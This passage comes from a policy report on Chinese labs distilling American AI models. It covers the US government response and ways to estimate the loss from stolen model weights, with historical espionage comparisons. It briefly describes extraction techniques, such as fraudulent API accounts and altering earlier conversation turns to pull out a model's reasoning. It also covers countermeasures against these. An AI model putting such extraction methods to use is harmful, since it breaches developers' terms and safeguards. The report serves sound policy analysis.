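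The advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in August and September 2025, and OpenAI released another, GPT-5, in August. Grok 4, released in July, is a borderline case. The first versions of V3 and R1 appeared in December 2024 and January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on the list existed.

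There may be an innocent explanation. DeepSeek released several updates to both models during 2025, including a version of V3 in December, and the later American models could have contributed to those. In that case the agencies gave the wrong end date, or merged evidence from different periods. The list of models that Moonshot used is also odd, because it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI had published that model's weights, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it. None of this shows that the campaigns did not happen. But sceptics of an accusation look for such mistakes, as they did after the Sony attack, and an advisory accusing a state of stealing weights would get much closer scrutiny.

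### How far the Chinese state was involved

The advisory says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but does not blame the state for them, and some of Anthropic's findings are evidence against state direction. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent sensitive Chinese government material to an American company when they forwarded their customers' requests. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police department. A government in control of these operations is unlikely to have let them expose its own police and soldiers. The Chinese government could still have known in general terms that the companies were distilling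 American models.

Beijing has said little about the evidence. Particle.news' summary *White House Says China Is Running 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns* reports that China's embassy in Washington rejected the April accusation as baseless. Moonshot did not reply to Johnson's request for comment on the Kimi K3 accusation before his article appeared. An accusation is easy to deny when the accuser has published conclusions but little evidence, and staying silent does a company no harm if no penalty follows.

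### What 151 million exchanges measure

Anthropic's figures cover periods of very different lengths, so the totals are misleading without a daily rate, even though they look like an unusually precise measure of the loss.

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic observed in 2026 | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
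| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the campaigns ran for the full three months. Moonshot had nearly twice as many exchanges as DeepSeek in total, but less than a third as many per day. The 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure and the 151 million for Alibaba alone cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the traffic, so the increase does not show that distillation grew ninefold.

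An exchange is one request and one reply, and it might be a single line of text or a long piece of programming work. Not every exchange in the table produced new training material. Moonshot's traffic included ordinary questions from its customers, and Z.AI used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period in June to clean up reasoning it had already extracted. Alibaba also had Claude help build the internal systems it uses to develop models, and that help might be worth more to it than many of the transcripts.

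Counting tokens would account for differences in the length of exchanges, but not in their value for training. A few thousand worked solutions to hard problems could teach a model more than millions of routine replies. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that smaller models reasoned much better after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. Anthropic says it found in its research significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. If so, much of the traffic may have added little, and stopping half of it might not have halved the benefit.

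Measuring what Alibaba gained would require training a Qwen model twice, with and without Claude's output, and comparing the results. Only Alibaba could do that properly. The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies thought distillation was worth, not how much ability they gained from it. Just Security had pointed out in April that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab, and the agencies' advisory includes no comparison that would show it.

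The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. They may well be right, but they give no corrected figure. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios said the resulting models appear to match American abilities at a fraction of the cost. A model can do well on the kinds of tasks it was trained to imitate but worse on unfamiliar ones. Moonshot itself says that K3 trails Fable 5 overall.

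Some of the most useful evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Such a delay gives a measure of distillation's value in months, which politicians can understand. But this explanation for the delay rests on one anonymous source, new limits on computing power could delay the release further, and Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week.

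The campaigns do not meet this report's test of measurable loss. The count of exchanges is large, but it does not measure harm, and nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce it.

### What the government and the companies did

The companies have responded most directly. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before answering, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. It also stops new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the reasoning, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advised developers to go further by subtly changing the answers they give suspected distillers, to make the copied data worse. The agencies also want companies to share information about suspicious accounts. According to Just Security, uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, had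 limited such sharing.

The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a meeting on 22 April. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign entities that had extracted abilities from American models, and the proxy networks that helped them. Their names would go on a public list. An interagency committee would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets.

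The bill originally made the Secretary of State responsible for identifying the culprits. A technical amendment in committee gave that job to the Secretary of Commerce. This is about as close as the distillation affair has come to raising the question of who should be in charge, and the committee treated the change as a drafting matter. The bill would give Commerce a new task without taking power from another department, so it would combine punishment with hardening.

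The bill does not appear to have become law. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Just Security suggested in April that it might be added to the annual defence bill, which would improve its chances of passing. Other proposals include the BLADE Act. In October, Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, described one that would work through NIST, the federal standards institute. None of these seems to have been enacted either.

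The executive branch has taken some firmer steps against Chinese companies, but not for distillation. The Pentagon's June list of Chinese military companies names companies with ties to China's military, and mainly restricts whom the Pentagon can do business with. On 24 November the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List, along with six companies linked to Megaspeed, a computing provider. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), officials cited the risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Officials did not cite Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude as a reason.

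A November rule restricting Chinese developers' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China could slow them more than any measure aimed directly at distillation. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The rule closes a loophole in controls that existed long before the distillation campaigns became public, so it should not be counted as a response to them, though they may have made it easier to justify.

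Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that, according to the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Commerce normally handles export controls. The White House can apparently have others take the lead without changing the law, which gives it less reason to reorganise agencies formally. Commerce still issued the rule under its own authority, and the government does not appear to have created, merged or split any agency because of distillation.

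### Trade talks as a brake

Relations with Beijing probably explain part of the restraint. In June, Reuters reported that the Trump administration had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, to avoid escalating tensions. A committee of officials from several agencies had approved the additions in 2025, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), which relayed the report. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked about it, said China opposed the use of such lists to suppress its companies, but he did not address distillation.

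The committee acted in 2025, so it cannot have been responding to the disclosures of February 2026. But those disclosures, and the official accusations that followed, do not seem to have led the government to put the listings into effect. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) found that as of October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Officials had already decided to punish DeepSeek, but they did not act on that decision even after accusing the company in public. Kingdon's theory says a crisis should help a ready-made proposal of this kind.

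The administration has accused Chinese developers and restricted their computing power while talks were under way, but it has been more reluctant to blacklist the best-known ones. The White House published the April memo three weeks before President Trump's visit to Beijing. It issued the chip rule on 16 November, the day he left for Asia, during a "fragile truce on trade" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). According to The Business Times, the rule took effect on 19 November, when Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

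Another reason for caution is that American firms have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security warns that freezing the developers' assets would raise hard questions for these firms. Cloud providers would also have to screen their customers more carefully. The delay may also be deliberate. Just Security argues that a penalty the president can postpone gives him something to bargain with, unlike an automatic one. But the threat only works if Beijing believes he will eventually impose the penalty, and each accusation without one makes that harder to believe.

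### Why stolen weights might provoke a stronger reaction

The dispute over distillation is partly about contracts. Developers sell their models' answers to the public but forbid customers to train rival models on them. Using a stolen payment card is an ordinary crime, but some of the conduct is harder to classify. SenseTime, for instance, bought transcripts from vendors and may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms for those exchanges. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report, relays criticism that the Model Theft Act relies too much on breaches of such terms, which are private, differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would limit the Act to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

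Model weights would probably count as a trade secret, but it is hard to say the same of answers that a developer sells to anyone who pays. IAPS notes that the Model Theft Act does not define distillation as trade-secret theft, and wants Congress to change this so that the president can use the 2023 sanctions law. The State Department used that law in October against the companies linked to Linwei Ding. After a theft of weights, the government could probably use it immediately.

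The public might also have less sympathy for a developer whose model was distilled than for one whose weights were stolen. Johnson notes that American developers trained their models largely on other people's work, mostly without consent or payment, and that several lawsuits are challenging this. If a developer complains that someone learned from its output, critics can reply that it learned from other people's work too. That reply is weaker when a foreign state has broken into the developer's computers, although people who dislike AI companies may still feel little sympathy.

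Birkland's focusing events are sudden, but Americans learned about distillation gradually, through a series of complaints, posts and reports over more than a year and a half. The 43 to 0 committee vote shows that legislators from both parties took the problem seriously, but not that voters were alarmed. Developers could also keep tightening their defences, for example by banning accounts, which made government action seem less urgent. Banning accounts would not stop a thief who already had the weights.

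For these reasons, the mild response to distillation is only weak evidence that the response to stolen weights would be mild. Trade diplomacy is more likely to matter in both cases. The government could accuse DeepSeek and Alibaba while leaving Beijing's role vague, and so protect its talks with Xi. It could not protect them this way if it had to accuse the Chinese state itself of stealing an American model.

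## Estimates of what a stolen model would cost the victim

A stolen model would be easier to value than distilled transcripts in one respect, because investigators could establish which model the thief had taken and its owner could test the original. They would still have to choose a measure, and training cost, lost revenue, months of lead and specific dangerous abilities give very different estimates for the same theft.

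### What the model cost and what it earns

The easiest figure to find is the training cost, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Like the token counts in the distillation campaigns, it measures effort rather than harm. It is also a poor guide to the thief's gain. It can understate that gain because it leaves out the failed experiments that taught the developer what to train, or overstate it because a Chinese developer that already has a nearly equal model saves only the cost of the last improvement.

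The loss can also be estimated from the developer's revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month, which is several times the cost of training a leading model. The loss would depend on how many customers left. None would leave if an intelligence service kept the model for its own staff. If the thief gave it to companies that undercut the developer, and 5% of the developer's revenue moved to them for three months, the loss would be about $800 million. The 5% and the three months are invented, and nobody could replace them with real figures in the first weeks after a theft.

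A stolen model might change little, because cheap rivals already exist. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the Chinese model costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scores 55 to Opus's 58 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But according to the newsletter Interconnects, many people pay for the most intelligent model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The restitution of less than $190,000 in the Ding case suggests that the losses a victim can document may be tiny.

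### How many months the thief gains

Months of lead are closer to what a government cares about, and people use the same unit to measure what the Soviet Union gained from atomic espionage. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open-weight model from the first day on which a closed model on public sale had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. By this measure, a Chinese intelligence service that stole Fable 5.2 that day would have gained about three months on the best Chinese model that anyone can download.

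The size of the gap depends on the date and even more on the test. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. The research group Epoch AI, using a different general index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model on that index in October was Z.AI's GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks made some time after January 2025, found a wider gap on tests whose questions are private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

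| What the comparison covers | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

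Published figures include both three months and ten months, so an official could cite the higher one to stress the damage and a sceptic could cite the lower one in response.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for what China has. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Moonshot presumably still has the earlier version. The gap in hacking ability between American models and open-weight ones may therefore be wider than the gap between American models and those inside Chinese companies. A theft would close only the gap with the companies' internal models for China.

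### Why an unreleased model would cost more

All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a developer finishes a model two months before releasing it, and its Chinese rivals are three months behind its released models. Stealing the unreleased model would gain them five months, compared with three for a released one.

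A public model's capabilities are also partly available to outsiders already. The Chinese companies that distilled Claude know a good deal about what it can do. Stealing an unreleased model would give them one that no outsider had ever queried, and software makers would have had no chance to use it to fix flaws in their products before an attacker found them.

The largest difference may be in AI research. Banerjee imagines a developer privately using a model that makes its research five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research and might overtake the leader. He thinks an unreleased model may be much less worth stealing if it does not speed up research in this way. The 2025 Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case and adds that a thief could use such a model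 to produce training data for the next one.

Some of this speed-up has already happened. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) reports that METR concluded abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the change.

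Outsiders cannot check how far ahead the private models are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. After a theft, the company would have the same reason to withhold evidence of how much it had lost.

### How quickly a stolen model goes stale

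The thief's gain shrinks with time because the developer keeps improving its models. One way to estimate how fast is with the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert ten hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the frontier time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

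Assume that the victim keeps up that pace and the thief cannot improve the stolen model at all. After t months, the stolen model's horizon as a share of the frontier's is

share = 2^(−t/3.6)

After three months, the stolen model's horizon would be 2^(−0.83), or about 56%, of the horizon of the victim's newest model. It would be about 26% after seven months and 10% after a year. If both models started with a horizon of 24 hours, the stolen one would still be at 24 hours after seven months, while the victim's newest model would be at about 92 hours.

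These percentages compare task lengths and do not measure usefulness. A model with a quarter of the frontier's horizon can still do all the work it could do on the day of the theft, including any hacking. Task difficulty also does not always rise in proportion to these multiples of length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mismatch occurs mostly below 30 minutes, so it may be smaller for today's best models.

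The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies both models' horizons by the same amount does not change the share. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer than 3.6 months, the share after seven months would be 22% or 29%, respectively.

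The thief's own country would also keep improving its models. If Chinese developers stay three months behind the public frontier, then three months after the theft of a public model they will have built something about as good themselves. A stolen copy that isn't improved therefore loses its advantage over the thief's own models after roughly as long as the thief was behind, which is about three months for general ability and perhaps six or seven for hacking. For the unreleased model in the earlier example, it would take five months.

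The first assumption to relax is the victim's pace, since a developer might slow down to rebuild its security after a theft, or speed up as AI does more of the research. METR's trend may also overstate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's had grown much more slowly since June than the trend implied. If Naam is right, a stolen model would stay close to the frontier for longer than the 3.6-month figure suggests.

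The thief could also improve its copy by training it further. Only the difference between the victim's and the thief's rates of improvement matters. If the thief improved its copy half as fast as the victim improved its own models, the effect on the share would be the same as if the victim slowed to half its pace.

| Assumption | Share after 3 months | Share after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Victim keeps its pace, thief cannot improve the copy | 56% | 26% |
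| Victim moves half again as fast, thief cannot improve the copy | 42% | 13% |
| Victim keeps its pace, thief improves the copy half as fast | 75% | 51% |
| Thief improves the copy as fast as the victim improves its models | 100% | 100% |
| Thief improves the copy a quarter faster than that | 116% | 140% |

The last row describes a thief that overtakes its victim, which would probably require the stolen model to speed up the thief's research a lot. A Chinese developer that is three months behind and normally moves as fast as the frontier would catch up in six months if the stolen model made its research 50% faster, because it would make nine months of progress while the victim made six. With a 10% speed-up, it would gain only 18 days over the same period.

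The smaller figure seems more plausible for a public model. Chinese developers already use their own models in their research, so a stolen one would help only to the extent that it was better than theirs. METR's factor of two compares Anthropic's recent progress with an earlier period, so it does not measure the benefit of replacing a good model with a slightly better one. An unreleased model that was much better at research could have a larger effect if the thief had the computing power to use it.

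### What a thief short of chips could do

Every running copy of a model occupies chips, so a thief with fewer chips can run fewer copies. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made models much better at hard problems in mathematics, programming and science by letting them use more computing power for each answer. A thief with few chips must therefore choose between running fewer copies and giving each copy less computing power per answer, which makes the answers worse.

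Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If each country gave the same share of its chips to a model, China could run about one copy for every seven in the United States. New capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. If both countries grow at that rate, China is very roughly a little over two years behind in computing power, far longer than its lag in models.

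These figures show where the chips are, not who uses them. Chinese companies have used computing power abroad, though the November chip rule restricts this. The American total is divided among competing developers and their customers, while the Chinese state could concentrate its chips on one project. If it used a tenth of the chips in China for a stolen model, that would be 1% of the world's AI computing power.

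How much the limit matters depends on what the thief wants to do. It would severely constrain a thief who tried to serve hundreds of millions of users or run a research programme on the scale of an American developer's. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that more AI labour recently doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing power getting in the way, which counts against the view that experiments are always the bottleneck. He thinks such a bottleneck could still appear later. Anthropic achieved its speed-up with far more chips than most Chinese developers have, so a thief might reach the bottleneck sooner. The Cipher Brief points out that the thief could save some computing power by distilling the stolen model into smaller ones.

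The limit would hardly restrict hacking. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Epoch's researchers gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Without human help, the model identified the flaws behind the fixes and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A stronger model would probably cost more to run, but even at ten times the price, $1 million would pay for a hundred such attacks.

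### Abilities that are hard to price

The Firefox test suggests that officials could also describe a loss by listing what the stolen model can do that no model previously available to the thief could. The same researchers could not repeat the attack on Google's Chrome browser with GLM-5.3. If a stolen American model could break into Chrome and the best Chinese model could not, independent testers could confirm the difference by repeating the experiment.

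Such a comparison would have to use the model without its safeguards because, as Banerjee notes, a thief would use it that way, perhaps for mass surveillance or weapons development. Paying customers get a version that refuses such requests. Stealing even a model that anyone can pay to use would therefore give the thief abilities that customers cannot buy, and the months-of-lead figures do not include these abilities.

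The most serious abilities are the hardest to demonstrate in this way. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that weaknesses in cryptography they had found and reported to the government posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The companies have an interest in keeping the public calm, but these precautions would make little sense if the findings were harmless.

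The new safeguards would not stop a foreign service that stole one of these models from using it. The written findings might not be in the weights, but a model that had found a weakness once could probably find it again, given enough computing power and someone who knew roughly where to look. The harm would depend on which encrypted messages the thief had already recorded, how quickly banks and governments could replace the affected systems, and whether the thief's own researchers would soon have made the same discovery anyway. None of this has a market price, and an official who justified a figure by naming the vulnerable system would reveal the target to other attackers.

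### Whether a theft could decide a race

Banerjee gives the main reasons to think that a theft would matter little. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the frontier model is not worth much more than what the thief can download for free, and a thief without enough chips could not use it at scale. The December figures support the first point for public models. They show a short lead of three months, which a stolen copy would lose in about that time if the thief did not improve it.

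The argument that theft would cause a decisive loss depends on AI speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts AI systems that fully take over AI research less than a year away. If that happened, a lead of a few months could be worth far more than it is today, because the first developer to build such systems might pull away from the others. At the current pace of progress, a developer three months behind can handle tasks 56% as long as the frontier's, but that falls to 42% if the pace rises by half. Stealing the leader's model just before AI takes over AI research could change which developer gets there first.

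Davidson moved strongly towards thinking that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards thinking that progress would then keep accelerating. Naam's evidence bears on both claims, because it suggests that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply.

The first view is closer to the truth for the general ability of a public model in late 2026, but not for hacking or cryptography. The second view deserves to be taken seriously for an unreleased model that is good at research. Even so, a theft alone would be unlikely to decide the race, because the thief would need enough chips to exploit the model and would have to keep improving it after the victim had noticed the theft and moved on. A theft would be most likely to decide the race if the thief already had a strong research programme and mainly lacked a better model.

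### What officials could announce in the first weeks

The quickest dollar estimate would come from the stock market. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so journalists could report a fall in its market value within hours, and anyone could check the figure. But the fall would reflect fears of lawsuits, new regulation and departing customers as well as the loss of the model, and it would not measure the country's loss. Officials might also cite a very large total, such as the FBI estimate, cited by The Cipher Brief, that Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. That estimate is too broad to be used to calculate the cost of a single theft.

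If the stolen model was public, officials could credibly announce its lead in months soon after investigators had identified the weights, because other people could repeat Raschka's calculation from public scores in an afternoon. The estimate would currently be about three months, and longer for hacking. It might well reassure people more than it alarmed them.

They probably could not do this for an unreleased model, or for one valued mainly for a secret ability. The developer would hold most of the evidence and would want to keep it from competitors, and intelligence agencies would have their own reasons for secrecy. An outside evaluator might provide some of the missing information. METR published its overall conclusions about Anthropic even though the company had removed much of the supporting evidence, and an evaluator with similar access could publish a rough estimate of how far ahead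 a stolen model had been. The public would have to trust that estimate without seeing all the evidence, and an evaluator not already working inside the company would need months to produce it.

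## Espionage cases that were followed by reorganisation

Governments have sometimes reorganised their security agencies within months of a spy case, even when nobody could say how much damage the theft had done. The theft did not necessarily cause the change. Officials may have planned it already, or pursued it for their own reasons while voters took little notice. The theft may also have exposed a government body that needed an overhaul regardless of who the thief was.

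| Case | When the public learned of it | What changed | Time from the news to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igor Gouzenko | February 1946 | US law on atomic energy and atomic secrecy, August 1946 | 6 months |
| Klaus Fuchs | February 1950 | Stricter British checks on officials, January 1952 | Nearly 2 years |
| Aldrich Ames | February 1994 | New US counterintelligence bodies, May 1994 | 10 weeks |
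| Robert Hanssen | February 2001 | Law establishing a national counterintelligence office, November 2002 | 21 months, but the president had ordered it before the arrest |
| Warhead secrets | January 1999 | Law creating a nuclear security agency, October 1999 | 9 months |
| Federal personnel files | June 2015 | New bureau for background checks, announced January 2016; work moved to the Pentagon by October 2019 | 7 months; over 4 years |

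All of these cases preceded some reform, so they cannot show how often a theft leads to none.

### Atomic spies and the secrecy law of 1946

On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, walked out with more than 100 secret documents. A newspaper and several government offices turned him away before the Canadian police took him in. His papers showed that Soviet military intelligence was running a spy ring in Canada. One member was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given his Soviet contact small samples of uranium.

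Canada's prime minister told the American and British leaders but kept the case from the public for five months. The American broadcaster Drew Pearson revealed it on 3 February 1946. Nobody has established who tipped him off, though historians' suspects include officials who wanted it made public. Attribution was unusually easy because Gouzenko had brought the embassy's papers and, soon after the first arrests, the Soviet government admitted that its military attaché had received secret information, which it called unimportant.

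Congress was already debating who should control atomic energy in peacetime. Senator Brien McMahon had proposed moving it from the Army to a civilian commission. After the news from Canada, senators changed a section of his bill on the "dissemination" of information into one on the "control" of information. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put nearly all information about making nuclear weapons into a new secret category called restricted data. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

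The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reorganised the American nuclear programme and tightened its secrecy, for different reasons. The Army's wartime project already needed a permanent successor, and Senator McMahon had introduced his bill before the public heard of the Gouzenko spy case. The case therefore does little to explain why the United States created the Atomic Energy Commission, though it helps to explain the commission's strict secrecy.

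Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, did much more damage than Nunn May. He had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and passed the bomb's plans to Soviet intelligence. In 1949 American codebreakers found evidence pointing to him in Soviet telegrams from the war. He confessed to a British interrogator in January 1950, so the British and American governments did not have to reveal the telegrams, which stayed secret until 1995. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in March 1950, and the Soviet government denied knowing him.

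Fuchs's arrest alarmed Americans, who had learned about the first Soviet atomic test only a few months earlier. A week later, Senator Joseph McCarthy began his campaign against alleged communists in the State Department. In September, Congress overrode Truman's veto to create a board to identify communist organisations. But legislators had been promoting similar bills since 1948, and the Korean War had begun in June. Neither Britain nor the United States reorganised its atomic or intelligence agencies because of Fuchs, even though MI5, Britain's security service, had cleared him more than once.

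Britain changed how it vetted officials. It had mostly checked their names against MI5's files, which could only catch people MI5 already knew about. In the spring of 1950 a committee began to consider "positive vetting", in which investigators look into a person's background, and the government introduced it in January 1952. By then the diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean had fled to the Soviet Union, and the United States was pressing Britain for better security. Fuchs's case started the reform, but the diplomats' defection and American pressure probably did more to complete it. Geoffrey Prime, who spied for the Soviet Union while working at Britain's signals intelligence agency, still passed the new checks several times.

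### How much time the spies saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Historians can only estimate how much time espionage saved, because nobody can observe when Soviet scientists would have succeeded without it.

In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway, drawing on Soviet sources and interviews for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated one to two years. The history of the Soviet designs gives some support to these estimates. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951, about 25 months after testing the copy. They might have tested their own design sooner if they had worked only on it from the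 start, but they also learned from building the copy, so 25 months is not a firm upper limit on the time the spies saved them.

The Soviet Union's shortage of uranium suggests a lower estimate of the time that espionage saved. A Nagasaki-type bomb needs plutonium, which the Soviet Union made from uranium in a reactor, and in 1945 it had very little uranium. The reactor did not start until June 1948, and there was only just enough plutonium for a bomb by the summer of 1949. If Soviet scientists could have finished a workable design of their own by then, the stolen design saved them little time. Espionage may also have helped them build the reactor and process its fuel, in which case it saved more. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project, distrusted the stolen material and had scientists check much of it, which reduced the time saved.

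American forecasts would suggest that espionage saved the Soviets much more time, about four years. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. Much of that gap was probably the CIA's own error, because it also knew little about Soviet industry and science.

The estimates still differ because they rest on different assumptions about what was holding the project back. Estimates of a stolen AI model's value would differ for the same reason, since that value would depend partly on whether the thief was short of chips.

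### Ames and the shift of authority to the FBI

Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years and spied for Moscow during the last nine. The CIA noticed in the mid-1980s that it was losing its Soviet agents one after another, but investigators did not match Ames's bank deposits with his meetings with a Soviet diplomat until the early 1990s. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) notes that he had bought a $540,000 house with cash on a salary of less than $70,000, which apparently raised no questions at the CIA.

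The FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, on 21 February 1994. The affidavit made public the next day accused him of spying for the Soviet Union and Russia, and he pleaded guilty in April. He admitted betraying "virtually all Soviet agents of the CIA" and of other services known to him. The Soviet Union executed at least ten of them.

Those deaths gave politicians a measure of the loss that needed no technical explanation, but it was incomplete. Hanssen, who was still undetected, had separately betrayed at least two of the executed men, so investigators in 1994 were blaming Ames for losses he had only partly caused. The count also left out the harm from false information. The CIA's inspector general later found that the agency had given senior officials reports from sources it knew or suspected Moscow controlled, without a proper warning. After a theft of model weights, politicians would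 probably have no count of victims, at least at first.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the arrests caused outrage and alarm across the country, but this is only moderate evidence of what voters felt because it comes from politicians who were themselves demanding action. Members of Congress called for cuts in aid to Russia and introduced security bills within days. President Clinton expelled the senior Russian intelligence officer in Washington but warned against letting the case disrupt relations with Russia. The Trump administration has similarly protected its talks with Beijing during the distillation dispute.

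On 3 May 1994 Clinton signed a directive that set up a National Counterintelligence Policy Board and a National Counterintelligence Center to coordinate efforts to catch foreign spies. It also put an FBI official in charge of the CIA's counterespionage group. In October, Congress required agencies to tell the FBI immediately if they saw signs that a foreign power had obtained their classified information. These steps moved some authority from the CIA to the FBI, so they count as a reorganisation, though a modest one that kept both agencies.

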